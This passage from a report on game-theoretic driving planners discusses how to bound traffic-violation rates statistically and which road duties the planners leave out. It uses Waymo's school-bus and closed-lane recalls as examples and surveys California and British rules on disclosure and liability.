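| Waterloo planner with priority parameters | Uncontrolled intersection, yield sign, stop signs | A few vehicles and pedestrians | 3 simulated scenes, 1 road test | Lawful driving in a few situations | No rate given |
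| Khakpour and colleagues | None | 2 vehicles | 93 near misses per setting | Collisions in 0 to 48%, depending on the weights | No |

None of the game-theoretic planners in the table has a measured rate of failing to yield. The studies that count such failures tested networks trained by self-play, imitation or other learning methods, along with simple car-following rules. We can't assume that the high violation rates they found apply to a planner that solves a game. But the studies do show that violations need to be counted directly, because a low collision rate doesn't mean that violations are rare.

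### What a clean record supports

Even a study that counts violations and finds none leaves some doubt. Suppose a planner fails to yield with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. The probability of n encounters without a violation is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

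(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Encounters without a violation | Rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | Up to 53% |
| 60 | Up to about 5% |
| 100 | Up to about 3% |
| 300 | Up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% |

A 3% failure rate would be high for a car in daily use. If the car had to yield 50 times a day, it would fail to do so more than once a day on average.

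Only encounters in which the ego vehicle has a duty to yield count towards n. If a planner never failed to yield in 100 runs, but only 20 of those runs required it to yield, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

The encounters also have to be independent. TrafficSignBench makes ten variants of each map by changing, for example, the traffic density and the car's starting speed. A planner that misjudges one roundabout may fail in all ten variants, so 200 scenes on 20 maps provide less information than 200 scenes on different maps. Rerunning an identical scene in a simulator without randomness adds no information.

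Finally, the bound holds only for encounters like those in the test. In Tartu, the same network drove both cars, and they had no collisions in 63 encounters. That result is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 5% between two copies of the network, but it sets no limit on how often the network would collide with a human driver on the main road who expects it to wait.

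## Which duties on the road lie outside these models?

Published planners mostly encode the duties to give way, stop at stop lines and keep to the speed limit. Drivers must also stop for a school bus that is picking up children, stay out of a lane closed by a road crew, and follow a police officer's hand signals even when they contradict the traffic light. These duties are harder to build into a planner because they can appear without warning and suspend the usual rules for a few minutes.

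| Duty | How these planners treat it |
|---|---|
| Giving way, stopping at stop lines, keeping to the speed limit | Many include at least one, through roles, costs or ranked aims |
| Making way for an emergency vehicle | Lee and colleagues' game includes an ambulance, but no duty to pull over for it |
| Crossing a line to pass an obstruction | Rulebooks allow it when a more important rule requires it |
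| Obeying an officer who directs traffic | Not modelled |
| Staying stopped for a school bus | Not modelled |
| Keeping out of a temporarily closed lane | Not modelled |
| Parking legally | Not modelled |

The passenger car in Lee and colleagues' game speeds up to avoid being hit by the ambulance behind it, but a driver in California would have to pull over to the right and stop until the ambulance passed.

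A game that starts when two cars approach a crossing point and ends when both are through doesn't cover parking. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The most common offence was using spaces meant for specific vehicles, such as tour buses, but some cars were double-parked or blocking bike lanes.

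### Moving out of a school bus's way

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some of them had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

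Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release deployed widely across the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

The fault resembles the behavior that courtesy terms produce in some planners. Moving aside would have helped a bus that was trying to leave, but this bus was waiting for children, and the law required the car to stay stopped. Waymo changed the priorities so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer outweighs staying stopped for a school bus. A planner that ranked staying stopped higher from the start would have avoided the error.

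Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but they continued to pass school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one case from 12 January 2026 in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

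An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car drove past, and so did five other vehicles.

Even a car that recognises a school bus's signals must apply the right state's rule. The street in Austin had two through lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop. Section 22454 of California's Vehicle Code doesn't require oncoming drivers to stop on a road with two or more lanes each way.

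NHTSA had already been investigating Waymo, and its letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), lists the system's ability to follow school-bus laws among the subjects of the investigation. In November 2026 it opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

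Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, so these counts don't give a violation rate.

### Closed lanes and traffic officers

Waymo has recalled its cars twice in 2026 for entering closed parts of freeways. Waymo describes the first set of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

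Waymo attributes the May incidents to its cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

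On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The agency told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the company's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and that the ban would last until Waymo demonstrated effective corrective action. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that it had also restricted freeway driving in other markets. A recall of all 4,488 cars followed on 19 November. Waymo had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways.

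Waymo filed a second recall that day, for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this problem on 6 November.

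In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after reports that some had broken more ordinary rules by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Full Self-Driving requires a human driver to supervise it, so a violation also means the driver did not intervene in time.

Waymo's cars crash much less often than their record with closed lanes would suggest. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Rivers gives Waymo's figure for serious crashes as 95% fewer. Both records can be accurate because a car can drive into a closed lane without hitting anything. But cars spend very little of their time near road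 crews, so a low crash rate across all driving is weak evidence about the danger to those crews.

### Errors that come before the game

A planner can solve a game correctly and still choose the wrong action if the game doesn't match the situation on the road. Suppose the light is green for car A and red for car B, but an officer in the intersection is holding A back and waving B through. If the planner gives B a penalty of 5 for going, the only equilibrium in Go and Yield is for A to go and B to yield, which is the opposite of what the officer is directing them to do.

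If a truck hides the officer from car A, A's planner still computes that A should go. B's driver obeys the officer and goes too, and each car loses 100. A faster or more accurate solver would produce the same mistake, because the penalty it was given is wrong.

Ranking traffic rules above other aims doesn't prevent this kind of error either. A school-bus rule might require that if a bus is showing its stop signals, the car stays stopped until the bus turns them off. A rule of this form is satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. If the car in Austin had used a planner that ranks rules this way, the assistant's "No" would have made the planner count zero violations for driving past the bus, the same as for waiting. The planner would then have chosen between the two based on a lower-ranked aim, such as saving time.

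If the vehicle misses a cone, it may take a closed lane to be open. The set of possible and permitted trajectories from which the planner chooses will then include trajectories through that lane, and the planner may even rate them best because the lane is empty.

Planners can allow for some of these errors by tracking their uncertainty. In Go and Yield, A should wait if the estimated chance that an officer is sending B through exceeds about 4%, the same threshold as when B might ignore the rules. This works only if the planner's model includes the possibility of an officer.

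Even when a car can see an officer clearly, it has a lot to interpret. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer's detour leads to a highway where the car isn't allowed. The car also has to decide whether a gesture is meant for it or for the driver behind, and how long the instruction lasts once the officer turns away. A game-theoretic model of who goes first can be applied only after the car has answered these questions.

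### What companies disclose about their planners

Waymo's recall reports describe software that predicts what other road users intend, tries not to hold up priority vehicles and prioritizes freeway hazards. They don't explain how the software combines these to choose a movement, or whether it solves a game. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what an automated car must handle on the road, but they don't test game-theoretic planners.

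Some companies have published more. NuTonomy's engineers described the rulebook in their production code, and Apple's researchers published the rewards used to train the Gigaflow network, though they tested it in simulation.

Regulators receive information that the public may not. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires a company applying to deploy cars to describe its safety case, the argument and evidence that its cars are safe. The safety case covers areas such as the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation, and the DMV can consult outside experts about it. The company must normally also have tested its cars for at least 50,000 miles on public roads.

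For cars that need no human driver to take over, the application also includes operating data on four subjects:

- miles driven
- collisions
- certain braking events
- cars that became immobilised

These data do not include traffic violations. Like the data from most tests of game-theoretic planners, they would not reveal a car that often went when it was another driver's turn but never hit anyone or braked hard.

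### What the law requires and who answers for a violation

Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, a police officer can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance that identifies the alleged violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 38752*). Officers have been able to use these notices since 1 July 2026. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, the notices make the manufacturer responsible, as there is no driver.

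The manufacturer normally has 72 hours to pass a notice on to the DMV. Maxwell reports that this falls to 24 hours if the officer requests a priority review because the car behaved dangerously. The notices cover failing to yield to pedestrians and running red lights. Under the *California Code, Vehicle Code*, as published by FindLaw, a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it. Counting notices would therefore measure rule-keeping only roughly, and would miss every violation no officer saw.

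California has also created a duty that human drivers don't have in this form. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. Sierra Daily News reports that companies may have their permits restricted or suspended if their cars violate the restriction. No camera can detect the boundary, so the car depends on the company to relay the order.

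To be authorised as self-driving under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The Act treats safety and legality as separate requirements. Travelling legally means having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

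In Britain, responsibility falls mainly on an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet these requirements. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the entity, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

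"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average human driving. Waymo credits its safety record partly to avoiding crashes caused by impairment and distraction, so the human drivers in its comparison include some who were drunk or looking at their phones. Driving like everyone else would not be enough either, because a car in Austin that copied the other traffic would have driven past the school bus.
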